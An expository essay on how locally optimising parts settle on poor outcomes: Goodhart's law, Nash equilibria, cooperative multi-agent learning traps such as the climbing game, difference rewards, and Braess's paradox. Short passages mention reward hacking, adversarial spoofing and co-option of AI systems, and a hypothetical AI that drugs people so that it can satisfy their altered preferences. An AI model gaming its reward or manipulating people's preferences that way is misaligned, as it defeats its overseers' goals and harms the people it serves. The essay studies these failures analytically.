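# Global targets pursued through local proxies: how locally optimising systems settle on poor outcomes

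## Global targets, local proxies and stable states that fall short

Large systems rarely work on their overall goal directly. They divide the work among parts, and each part pursues a more local target, such as a waiting-time figure for a hospital department, profit for a firm or a numerical reward for a learning program. Economists, game theorists and AI safety researchers have all studied how every part can do well by its own measure while the whole does badly, and how this state can last.

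A *global target* is the outcome by which people mean to judge the whole system. A *local proxy* is a more immediate quantity that one part of the system optimises instead. A *local optimiser* is a part, such as an agent, module, driver or firm, that improves its own proxy while treating the rest of the system as fixed.

In the early 2000s, the government wanted patients in English hospitals to spend less than four hours in accident and emergency departments. The global target was the health of everyone in need of urgent care, including people who had not yet reached a hospital. The local proxy was the share of patients who got through the department in time, and each department was a local optimiser. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, report that some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.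 This kept the measured share high, but a waiting ambulance cannot answer another call, so the practice may have delayed help for seriously ill people elsewhere.

The targets had some effect. By the end of March 2003, almost no patient in England had a reported wait of more than twelve months for planned admission, compared with 10 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used the English regime. But some of the reported improvement may not have been real. According to official figures for 2004/05, 96 per cent of emergency patients were within the four-hour target, while a survey of patients put the figure at 77 per cent. Nobody audited the data systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how far gaming had offset the gains.

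### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known warning about such figures in a paper on British monetary policy, written for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. "Any observed statistical regularity", Goodhart wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers the following year, identifies Goodhart's paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

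Strathern's sentence is easier to remember and makes a much stronger claim. Goodhart was thinking of a statistical relationship that a central bank observes and then uses to guide policy, and he claimed only that it tends to fail. Neither wording explains why the relationship should fail, and there are several reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, consider a regulator who cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and who therefore accepts any state of the world in which M is high enough. They distinguish four variants. The following basketball examples illustrate them, and all but the last come from Manheim's forum post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*.

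- Regressional: selecting for a proxy also selects for the noise in it, so the tallest recruits will be worse players than their height suggests.
- Extremal: hard selection leads into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds; Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: intervening on the proxy fails to move the goal, as when someone who hopes to grow taller takes up basketball.
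- Adversarial: other agents with goals of their own exploit the proxy, as when a hopeful recruit wears thick soles to the measuring.

The regressional variant is the mildest. Suppose the proxy is M = G + X, where the goal G and the noise X are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A state that scores 4 on the proxy then has an expected true value of 2. Selection has still helped, since the average state is worth 0, but the expected value is only half the score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this loss as unavoidable for any inexact measure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that a Bayesian estimate, which shrinks high scores towards the average, removes the predictable overestimate. It usually cannot recover the missing information, and it is only as reliable as its assumptions.

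The loss can be much greater than half. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which the outcome depends on how common extreme values of the goal are relative to extreme errors in the proxy. If extreme values of the goal are more common, selecting for ever higher proxy scores keeps finding better states. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further selection stops helping, and in the worst cases it lowers the expected value of the goal. A proxy that has worked well over the ordinary range may therefore still fail under heavy optimisation.

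### Proxy gap, coordination failure and target drift

The *proxy gap* is the difference between what a proxy rewards and what the global target needs. A single optimiser can produce it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) surveys the literature on reward hacking, in which an AI system earns its reward in ways its designers did not intend, and concludes that the gap widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. The hospital managers who kept ambulances waiting, for example, may not have wished anyone harm. Measuring time from the ambulance's arrival would have prevented that particular trick, but the managers might have found another.

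A *coordination failure* is a poor joint outcome that persists because no part can improve matters by changing alone. Better measurement may not fix it. *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) gives an example, here with numbers filled in. Ten players each need a connection between the same two points. One link costs 10, another costs 1.1, and the users of a link split its cost equally. Suppose all ten are on the expensive link and pay 1 each. A player who moved alone to the cheap link would pay the full 1.1, so nobody moves, even though each would pay only 0.11 if all ten moved together. A lone move would also raise the total cost from 10 to 11.1, because the group would then be paying for both links, so a player judging by the total cost would not move alone either.

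*Target drift* is a change in the global target, or in the state that best meets it, caused by the environment's response to the system. Manheim and Garrabrant give an example of the milder form, in which a planner chooses windmill sites using an accurate model of wind speeds. Enough windmills in one area alter the wind, so the best site for the next one is no longer the one the model predicted. They classify this as causal Goodhart and stress that it can happen even when the planner has no uncertainty or misunderstanding. Demski and Garrabrant describe a more troubling form, in which the target itself changes. An AI system built to satisfy human preferences might give people a drug that makes them want nothing except the drug. It would then satisfy their new preferences completely, though the same people would have been appalled by this outcome before they took the drug.

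A feedback loop can reinforce a proxy gap without causing target drift. For example, a model may predict more crime in one district, so more police go there and find more crime. When the model next learns from the records, they confirm its prediction. The recorded crime rate has changed, but the true rate and the best way to deploy the police may not have.

### Why a stable state need not be a good one

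The prisoner's dilemma is the usual introduction to game theory's precise terms for states that persist. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police hold two robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells, and a prosecutor invites each to confess. Roughgarden and Tardos set the sentence at 4 years each if both confess and 2 years each if they coordinate on staying silent. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the silent partner serves 5 years. Each entry in the payoff table gives their years in prison, Tanya's first.

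| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya stays silent | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| Tanya confesses | 0, 5 | 4, 4 |

If Cinque stays silent, Tanya serves 2 years if she stays silent too and none if she confesses. If Cinque confesses, she serves 5 years if she stays silent and 4 if she confesses. Confessing gives her the shorter sentence either way, and Cinque faces the same choice, so both confess and serve 4 years each.

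That outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a joint state in which no agent gains, by its own measure, from changing only its own action. If uᵢ is agent i's payoff, xᵢ its action and x₋ᵢ everyone else's, then uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) for every alternative xᵢ′. A prisoner who switched to silence alone would serve 5 years instead of 4. Mutual silence would be better for both prisoners, so the outcome is also *Pareto-dominated*, which means that another feasible state is better for at least one agent and worse for none.

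The *price of anarchy* measures the loss as the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost. Here it is 8 / 4 = 2. For the ten players and their two links it is 10 / 1.1, or about 9. But the cheap link is also an equilibrium, since any player who switched away alone would pay more, and the group could settle there with no loss. A high price of anarchy means that a bad equilibrium exists, but the system may not end up in it.

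A *component-wise maximum* is a state that no change to one component at a time can improve, though changing several together might. It differs from a Nash equilibrium in that each change is judged by a single score for the whole system, not by the payoff of the agent who makes it. Team theory, the study of decision-makers with one common objective, calls this person-by-person optimality. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) notes that any strategy that is best for the team has this property. A strategy can also have the property without being best for the team. With total cost as the score, for example, ten players on the expensive link are at a component-wise maximum but far from the best state.

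The prisoners' total sentence is not at a local minimum, because it would drop from 8 years to 5 if Tanya alone fell silent. But Tanya would serve all 5. So the dilemma contains a proxy gap as well as a coordination failure, because each prisoner minimises their own sentence and ignores what a confession does to the other. Textbooks tend not to distinguish the two problems, which matters only when someone has to choose a remedy.

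A state can be Pareto-optimal and still miss a global target. Three of the four cells in the table are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no feasible state dominates them, because a lone confessor who goes free cannot do any better. Mutual silence gives the fewest total years. If the target counted Tanya's years double, her lone confession would be best, with a weighted total of 5 against 6 for mutual silence. The prosecutor wants two convictions, so the best cell for him or her is mutual confession, the only dominated one. Many states can be Pareto-optimal at once, and choosing among them requires a criterion other than the players' rankings. Roughgarden and Tardos make the related point that self-interested behaviour can approximate an optimum only when the objective has some relation to what the players want.

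The ambiguity disappears when all the agents receive the same payoff, because they then rank the states in the same order. *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* observes that the best joint strategy in such a game is both Pareto-optimal and a Nash equilibrium, whereas other games may have no state that is both, as with Tanya and Cinque. The converse, that every equilibrium is best for the team, is harder to guarantee. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) proves it for teams with identical costs, but only under further assumptions about the problem.

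Which outcome is stable also depends on the rules. If the prisoners' associates could punish any confession with the equivalent of 3 more years in prison, each prisoner would do better by staying silent, whatever the other did. Mutual silence would then become the equilibrium, and no one would suffer the punishment. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies this standard economic reasoning to AI systems in which a supervising agent delegates subtasks to other agents. Where the sub-agents' goals diverge from the supervisor's, changing the rules can change the equilibrium they reach.

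### Where the comparison with an equilibrium is exact

A system is at a Nash equilibrium exactly when each part is giving its best response to what the others are doing, but a real system may never reach that state. Roughgarden and Tardos note that uncoordinated local improvement reaches an equilibrium reasonably quickly in many of the games they study, but that this is not guaranteed for some important classes of network game. People do not always settle into an equilibrium either. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash replied that this proved nothing about a single round, since repetition lets a player reward or punish earlier moves.

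Many learning programs follow gradients rather than computing best responses. They adjust their settings in small steps that raise the reward, and stop when no small step helps. In an equilibrium, no player can gain from a change of any size. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) points out that a locally optimal set of strategies may therefore fail to be an equilibrium, since some player might still gain by switching to a very different strategy. It also shows that if all players share one payoff, and the game and their strategies are symmetric, every local optimum is a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

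Selection stretches the comparison further, because it doesn't require anything to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes populations in which members play the prisoner's dilemma and those who do better reproduce faster. Using the prison sentences in the table, suppose a fraction p of the population always stays silent and the rest always confess. Against a random opponent, a silent member expects a sentence of 5 − 3p and a confessor expects 4 − 4p. The confessor's sentence is shorter at every value of p, so confessors spread and the average sentence rises from 2 towards 4. The population ends up confessing, as two calculating prisoners would, but no member has compared any options, so the members' reasons can't explain the outcome.

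### From one optimiser to several

Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant included a regulator and an agent, but they left most of the interaction between agents for later. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) took up that interaction and sets out five failure modes. It was alignment theory's first systematic extension of Goodhart's law to several optimisers.

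- Accidental steering: several agents together alter the system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate, and an ordinary Goodhart failure follows.
- Coordination failure: agents clash even though their goals are potentially compatible.
- Adversarial misalignment: an opponent exploits a victim's incomplete model of how the opponent can influence the system.
- Input spoofing or filtering: an opponent plants false evidence in what the victim learns from, or hides true evidence.
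- Goal co-option: an opponent controls the machinery on which the victim runs or relies, and alters its reward, data or output.

Accidental steering and coordination failure can happen without anyone intending harm. In one of Manheim's toy models, each agent raises its own variable, and the common goal improves with the sum of the variables until the sum passes a threshold, after which everyone loses. With a threshold of 10, four agents contributing 2 each are safe at 8. If each contributes 3, the sum is 12 and they all lose, though no agent raised its contribution by more than 1 or could see what the others were doing. Manheim's example is fishing fleets in separate regions that each watch only their local catch while the whole population nears collapse. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, raised the price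 of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

Manheim uses "coordination failure" more loosely than the definition above, to cover any wasteful clash. In the model behind it, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. If every agent halved its bid, the shares would stay the same and the agents would have more money left to put the resource to use. Manheim adds that such failures can be stable, and hard to escape even for agents with identical goals.

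The general argument is that any agent's model of the world must be simpler than the world, and that the gap is wider when other agents are also modelling and reacting. That seems right, but it establishes only that errors will occur, not how often or how much harm they will do, and Manheim conceded that the failures seen by then had been minimally disruptive. In a forum post, Manheim hoped the list of failure modes was exhaustive and free of overlaps, but was unsure of both. The list omits a case that matters here, in which a target drifts without any opponent. Manheim remarks that the more optimisation a system undergoes, the more it will change, yet the only listed mode in which the goal itself changes is co-option, where an opponent changes it.

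## Learning agents that share one reward and still settle for less

The simplest way to close a proxy gap is to give every agent the global reward. Engineers often train teams of learning programs this way. After each round, every program receives the same score for the team's performance, so none can gain at another's expense. But there may still be equilibria worse than the best one, and standard learning methods often settle in one of them.

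When agents share one reward, an equilibrium can be worse than the best outcome by any amount. Garrido-Merchán (2026) proves this in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive nothing if both choose 0, K if both choose 1, and a penalty of −P if they differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched alone would incur the penalty, and K can be arbitrarily large. The proof shows only that a bad equilibrium exists, and learners would probably avoid this one. Against a partner who chooses at random, action 1 earns (K − P)/2 on average and action 0 earns −P/2, so two learners that start by choosing at random would both come to prefer action 1. To trap such learners, a game would have to give the worse equilibrium's action the higher average reward against a random partner.

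### The climbing game

Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier published such a game in 1998, and researchers now call it the climbing game. Two agents each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the reward listed for that pair of choices.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

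The cells with rewards 11 and 7 are equilibria. If either agent alone moves from 11, the reward drops to −30 or 0. From 7, it drops to −30 or 6 if only agent 1 moves, and to −30 or 0 if only agent 2 moves. The 5 in the corner is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 could switch to B and raise the reward to 6.

Learning agents usually start by choosing actions more or less at random, and they rate each action by the average reward that follows it. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero et al., 2024) calculates these averages for two agents that both start at random.

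| Action | Average for agent 1 | Average for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.3 | (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.3 |
| B | (−30 + 7 + 0) / 3 = −7.7 | (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.7 |
| C | (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 = 3.7 | (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.7 |

C looks best to both agents, so both choose it more often and the reward approaches 5. Once agent 1 reliably chooses C, agent 2 does better with B, which raises the reward to 6. Agent 1 then does better with B as well, which raises the reward to 7, where it stops rising. If agent 2 divided its choices between A and B, it would have to choose A about 77 per cent of the time before A became agent 1's best action, but by this stage agent 2 has almost stopped choosing A.

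A bigger reward would not necessarily help. If the 11 became 30, a beginner would still average 0 from A, which is less than either agent would average from C.

This is called *relative overgeneralisation*. An agent comes to prefer an inferior action because it works tolerably well whatever the partner does, whereas the best action works well with only one of the partner's actions. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, connect it with *shadowed equilibria*. A joint choice shadows an equilibrium if some move by one agent alone away from the equilibrium leads to a lower reward than any such move away from the joint choice. In the climbing game, such a move from the cell worth 11 can lead to −30, while the worst result of one from the cell worth 5 is 0, so the cell worth 5 shadows the one worth 11. It also shadows the cell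 worth 7, though the learners can get from 5 to 7 in two safe steps.

### What standard methods earn

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, tested nine widely used methods on the climbing game, training each five times. An episode lasted 25 rounds, so a team would score 175 if it earned 7 every round, or 275 if it earned 11. They also used Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, where k is zero or negative.

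| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | k | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 1: B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | 10 | 0 | k |

Both cells worth 10 and the middle cell worth 2 are equilibria. Against a random partner, A and C each average (k + 10)/3 and B averages 2/3, so B looks better once k falls below −8. The results fit this arithmetic. With k at 0, all nine methods earned the maximum of 250 or slightly less. With k at −25, −50, −75 or −100, all nine earned about 50, or 2 a round.

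In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later tested newer methods, including their own OptiMAPPO, on the same games. The table combines selected scores from the two papers.

| Method | Climbing | Penalty, k = 0 | Penalty, k from −25 to −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL (each agent learns action values alone) | 195 | 250 | 50 |
| IPPO (each agent adjusts its own policy alone) | 175 | 250 | 50 |
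| MAPPO (as IPPO, with shared information in training) | 175 | 250 | 50 |
| COMA (estimates each agent's own contribution) | 185 | 250 | 50 |
| HATRPO (agents update in turn) | 150 | 250 | 50 |
| OptiMAPPO (ignores disappointing results) | 275 | 250 | 250 |

The averages of 195 and 185 both exceed 7 a round. Only the cell worth 11 gives more than 7, so some teams in the climbing game must have found it. HATRPO's 150 is equivalent to 6 a round, just below the 7 of the inferior equilibrium.

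### A critic that sees every action

One plausible explanation is that each agent knows too little about the others, so many methods use a *centralised critic*, a learned estimate of how good each combination of actions is. The critic guides the agents during training, and they then act without it. In the climbing game, such a critic can learn the whole payoff table, including the payoff of 11.

Lyu and colleagues prove that a centralised critic does not remove the trap. Agent 1 still acts without knowing agent 2's choice, so the update to its probability of choosing A must average the critic's values over agent 2's choices. If agent 2 chooses at random, 11, −30 and 0 again average −6.3. A decentralised critic, whose only input is agent 1's action, learns the −6.3 directly. The two critics give the same expected update, and the centralised critic's updates vary at least as much from one sample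 to the next.

They also trained each kind of team 50 times on the climbing game, and both kinds settled on the cell worth 5. A single controller that chose both actions always found the cell worth 11. It is a little odd that the teams stopped at 5, since agent 2 could have gained by moving to B. Perhaps the agents had almost stopped trying B by then, and so were too slow to learn that it was better.

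The proof assumes that both critics have finished learning and give accurate values. In practice, a centralised critic may be easier to train. Papoudakis and colleagues found that centralised training helped in several harder tasks where each agent saw only part of its surroundings, but MAPPO did no better than IPPO, its decentralised counterpart, in the climbing and penalty games.

### Ignoring the partner's mistakes

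The averages mislead because they include low rewards caused by the partner's mistakes. MAPPO makes an action more likely when the result is better than expected and less likely when it is worse. OptiMAPPO changes one step of MAPPO to deal with this problem, treating every worse-than-expected result as neutral. An agent that tries A and receives −30 therefore does not learn to avoid A, but it still learns to repeat A if it receives 11.

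More exploration alone was not enough. Zhao and colleagues tested MAVEN and NA-MAPPO, two methods designed to make agents try a wider range of behaviour, and both scored 175 in the climbing game and 50 in the penalty game with negative k. Beyond these small games, OptiMAPPO beat strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. It learned more slowly at first on simulated robots, probably because it discards useful information from bad results.

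Optimism can mislead agents when rewards are partly random. Palmer and colleagues describe a climbing game in which two agents that both choose B receive 14 half the time and nothing otherwise. B is worth 7 on average, but an agent that remembers only its best results will prefer B's 14 to A's 11. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. An adjustable version of their method reduces the influence of bad results rather than ignoring them, but they left its use with random rewards to future work.

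A compromise called lenient learning ignores most bad results at first and gradually returns to ordinary averaging. Palmer and colleagues tested it, along with a milder form of optimism, in a longer version of the climbing game where two firefighters must coordinate to put out a fire. Each firefighter has to make one irreversible choice along the way. Both methods mostly found good joint policies when the firefighters could see each other make this choice, but settled for worse ones when they couldn't. A third method, which discarded episodes whose total reward fell outside an expected range, consistently found the best policy in both settings.

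Another approach has each agent assume that the others will do whatever is best for the team. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) explains this with a stag hunt, a game in which two agents each choose a risky or a safe action. The risky action gives a reward of 4 if the partner also takes it and 0 otherwise. The safe action gives 3 if the partner takes the risky one and 2 if the partner also plays safe. If the partner chooses at random, the risky action averages 2 and the safe one 2.5, so the safe action looks better. An agent that assumes its partner will do what is best for both compares 4 with 3 instead, and takes the risky action. The method reached the best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-by-two games without a conflict of interest, and in three larger games, including the climbing game.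 It is hard to scale because it has to compare combinations of actions, and ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 combinations. The paper offers an approximation for larger teams.

Garrido-Merchán regards optimistic methods as ways to choose among equilibria, not as better learning in general, and this seems right. They build in a belief about the partner, which helps only where that belief is roughly true.

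Agents that learn a best equilibrium may still fail with new partners. The penalty game has two best equilibria, and separately trained teams may learn different ones. In one team, agent 1 might choose A and agent 2 choose C, while another team does the reverse. Each team scores the maximum of 10. But if agent 1 from the first team plays with agent 2 from the second, both choose A and receive the penalty k. Garrido-Merchán therefore recommends testing agents with partners from other training runs, since high scores within each team don't reveal the problem.

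### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Language models can now solve both games almost immediately if they receive enough information. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini write each agent's policy as program code after reading the partner's code. The agents immediately reached 11 in the climbing game, and reached 10 in the penalty game after one update. But the prompt described the game, and the procedure kept whichever pair of programs had earned the highest total reward, which makes the problem much easier than it is for agents that see only their own actions and rewards. In a grid world where two agents had to collect food together, the method's results were unstable and got worse late in training.

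*Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) examines sampling error, the chance difference between how often joint actions occur in training and how often the agents' policies imply they should. Reducing this error could make training more reliable, but it can't be enough in the original climbing game, where even the exact averages favour C. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) focuses on where learning starts to converge, because each agent's update changes the others' returns and so affects which equilibrium they approach.

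Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) correct a tendency of some methods to overestimate the value of joint actions in *QSIM*. They report that the correction matched or improved on the original methods in all their tests, which included matrix games. Learning from a shared reward alone is evidently still hard enough that games with nine cells are useful tests.

### Measuring one agent's contribution

An agent in a team of two can detect how its own choices affect the shared reward, but an agent in a large team often cannot. Suppose 1,000 agents each choose 0 or 1, and the global reward G is the number who choose 1. Every agent should choose 1, and there is no bad equilibrium. But while the others choose at random, their choices make G vary with a standard deviation of about 16, and a single agent's choice changes G by only 1. An agent would need roughly 2,000 trials of each action for the difference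 in average reward to reach two standard errors.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer worked on this problem at NASA from the late 1990s, in a research programme they called Collective Intelligence. They wanted to find rewards that would lead a large group of learners, each pursuing its own reward, to do well by a global measure. Their best-known answer is the *difference reward*:

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

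Here aᵢ is agent i's action, a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, and cᵢ is a fixed default action for agent i. The reward is what the team achieved minus what it would have achieved if agent i had taken the default action and the others had acted as they did. Wolpert and Tumer called one form of it the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

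In the example with 1,000 agents, let the default be 0. If agent i chooses 1, G is one higher than it would have been with the default, so Dᵢ is 1, and if it chooses 0, Dᵢ is 0. The other agents' contributions appear in both terms and cancel, so a single trial of each action is enough to show the agent which is better.

The difference reward also keeps the agent working for the team. Suppose agent i switches from aᵢ to another action aᵢ′ while the others stay as they are. Its reward changes by

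Dᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = G(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

because the subtracted term is the same before and after. Whatever raises the agent's reward therefore raises G by exactly as much. *Local–global alignment* is the more general property that whatever raises a part's local reward also raises the global target, with the other parts held fixed. Any fixed default preserves it. How much easier learning becomes depends on G, since the subtraction removes the others' influence completely only where it does not interact with what agent i does.

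Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on simulated data networks in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2002). A conventional router sends traffic along whichever path looks fastest and ignores the delay this causes to other traffic. Routers that learned from the new kind of reward achieved a lower total delay, although they had less information and had to estimate delays from experience. They also almost always avoided Braess's paradox, in which adding a link to a network slows its traffic. Because the conventional routers followed a misaligned proxy, the comparison is better evidence that aligning rewards helps than that making them easier to learn does.

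The main practical difficulty is the second term, because computing it requires knowing what G would have been if the agent had acted differently. In a simulator, designers can rerun the round with that agent's action changed. Otherwise they need an estimate or a substitute, such as the learned local rewards in some AI pipelines.

### Why the worse equilibrium remains

The difference reward makes an agent's contribution visible, but it does not remove the trap in the climbing game. If agent 1's default action is C, its difference reward in each cell is the original reward minus the reward for C in the same column.

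| Agent 1's difference reward | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 11 | −36 | −5 |
| Agent 1: B | −30 | 1 | −5 |
| Agent 1: C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every number in a column has fallen by the same amount, so agent 1 ranks its actions exactly as before, whatever agent 2 does. If agent 2 is on B, agent 1 receives 1 for staying on B, −36 for A and 0 for C. Agent 2 also does best by staying on B: with C as its own default, it receives 7 on B, −30 on A and 0 on C. The inferior equilibrium therefore remains. The early drift towards C also remains, because against a random partner agent 1 now averages −10 on A, −11.3 on B and 0 on C.

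The same is true of any game and any fixed default, because the subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action and so can never change which action is best for agent i. If the agents take turns in a game with finitely many actions, and each moves only when that raises its difference reward, then G rises at every move. The agents therefore cannot cycle and must eventually stop, but they stop at the first component-wise maximum they reach.

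COMA, one of the methods in the table of scores, uses a close relative of the difference reward. It replaces the fixed default with the expected value over the agent's own possible actions, keeping the other agents' actions unchanged. COMA averaged 185 in the climbing game and 50 in the penalty game whenever k was negative. These scores are what one would expect from the algebra, but they are not a clean test of the idea because Papoudakis and colleagues found that COMA's estimates were very noisy.

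### When improving one agent at a time is enough

Some teams cannot get stuck in this way. The economist Roy Radner proved the central result in *Team Decision Problems* (1962). He studied teams whose members share one payoff but have different information, and each member follows a rule for acting on what they know. Radner assumed that the payoff is a smooth and concave function of all the actions together. Concave means that the payoff halfway between two joint actions is never less than the average of their payoffs. Under some further technical conditions, any set of rules that no single member can improve is the best possible set for the team.

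The reason is easiest to see without the private information. Suppose no agent can raise G by changing its own action, and no action is at the edge of its permitted range. The slope of G is then zero in each agent's direction. If G is smooth, these slopes determine its slope in every other direction, including those in which several agents move at once, so G is flat in all directions. A concave function that is flat at some point can't be higher anywhere else.

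Radner also assumed that no member's action affects what another member observes. Without this assumption, the linear rules that are best in his version of problems with quadratic costs and normally distributed noise may no longer be best. Hans Witsenhausen showed this in 1968 with an example of two controllers, in which the second observes a noisy result of the first one's action.

Agents can still settle for less when their shared reward is concave but not smooth. Suppose one workshop makes x left shoes and another makes y right shoes. A pair sells for 3 and each shoe costs 1 to make, so the joint profit is G = 3 min(x, y) − x − y. G is concave but has a sharp ridge where x equals y. With ten shoes of each kind, the profit is 10. One extra shoe of either kind would reduce it to 9, and one fewer to 8, so neither workshop gains by changing its output alone. If both doubled their output, the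 profit would be 20.

The argument also fails for discrete choices, because there are no small steps whose slopes could be compared. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with private information. Two rescuers look for a victim behind one of two doors, and each receives a separate signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. They score 10 if both enter the correct door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and −20 if they split up. If both follow their signals, they average −0.4. They would average 0 if they ignored the signals and agreed on a door in advance. But if only one of them switched to a fixed door, the average would drop to −7, so following the signals is stable. If splitting up scored −2 instead, following the signals would average 5.36, the best they could do without sharing them.

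Agents in the climbing game could try to create small steps by randomising. The expected reward is a smooth function of their probabilities, but it multiplies one agent's probabilities by the other's and is not concave. If both agents start on B and gradually shift towards A together, the expected reward falls from 7 to −10.5 when each chooses A half the time, and returns to 7 only when each chooses A about 95 per cent of the time.

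## Drivers who each take their own fastest route

Drivers in a city share no reward. If the global target is the total time everyone spends travelling, each driver's local proxy is their own travel time, which omits the delay they cause to others. The travel time this omission adds is easy to calculate in a small network but much harder to measure in a real city.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the simplest example in 1920. Many drivers travel from one town to another by either of two roads. The slow road always takes an hour. The fast road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. Unless everyone is on the fast road, it takes less than an hour, so anyone on the slow road can save time by switching. All drivers therefore end up on the fast road, and the average trip takes an hour.

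If a share x took the fast road and the rest took the slow one, the average time would be

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1

This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. Saray, Pozderac and colleagues (2025) use the example in *The benefit of ignorance for traffic through a random congestible network* to introduce the price of anarchy, which here is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

The equilibrium is weakly Pareto-dominated by an even split, in which half the drivers finish in 30 minutes and the other half still take an hour. Drivers on the slow road gain nothing from the split, so no driver has a reason to volunteer for the slow road.

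At the climbing game's inferior equilibrium, neither agent could raise the team's reward by moving alone. But on Pigou's roads, any driver could reduce the total time by moving to the slow road, because everyone left on the fast road would go slightly faster. The whole loss comes from the proxy gap, because drivers minimise their own time instead of the total.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's trip longer. HEGL's *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem*, from Heidelberg University, works through a version with 4,000 drivers travelling from Start to End.

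One route goes through A. The road from Start to A takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and the road from A to End always takes 45. The other route goes through B and has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order, 45 minutes from Start to B and T/100 from B to End. The drivers divide evenly, 2,000 to each route, and everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now suppose the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time. Going from Start to B through A takes at most 40 minutes, even if all 4,000 drivers do it, while the direct road takes 45. Going from A to End through B also takes at most 40 minutes, compared with 45 by the direct road. The route from Start to A to B to End is therefore the fastest whatever the other drivers do. Everyone takes it, and each trip lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85.

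The best use of the network lies between these two states. If y drivers take the shortcut and the others divide evenly between the old routes, each of the two congestible roads carries 2,000 + y/2 drivers. The total time in minutes is

2 · (2,000 + y/2)² / 100 + 45 · (4,000 − y)

which is lowest at y = 500. Each congestible road then carries 2,250 drivers and takes 22.5 minutes.

| | Drivers on the shortcut | Their time | Time on the old routes | Mean time |
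|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the shortcut | 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| Lowest total time | 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| Equilibrium | 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

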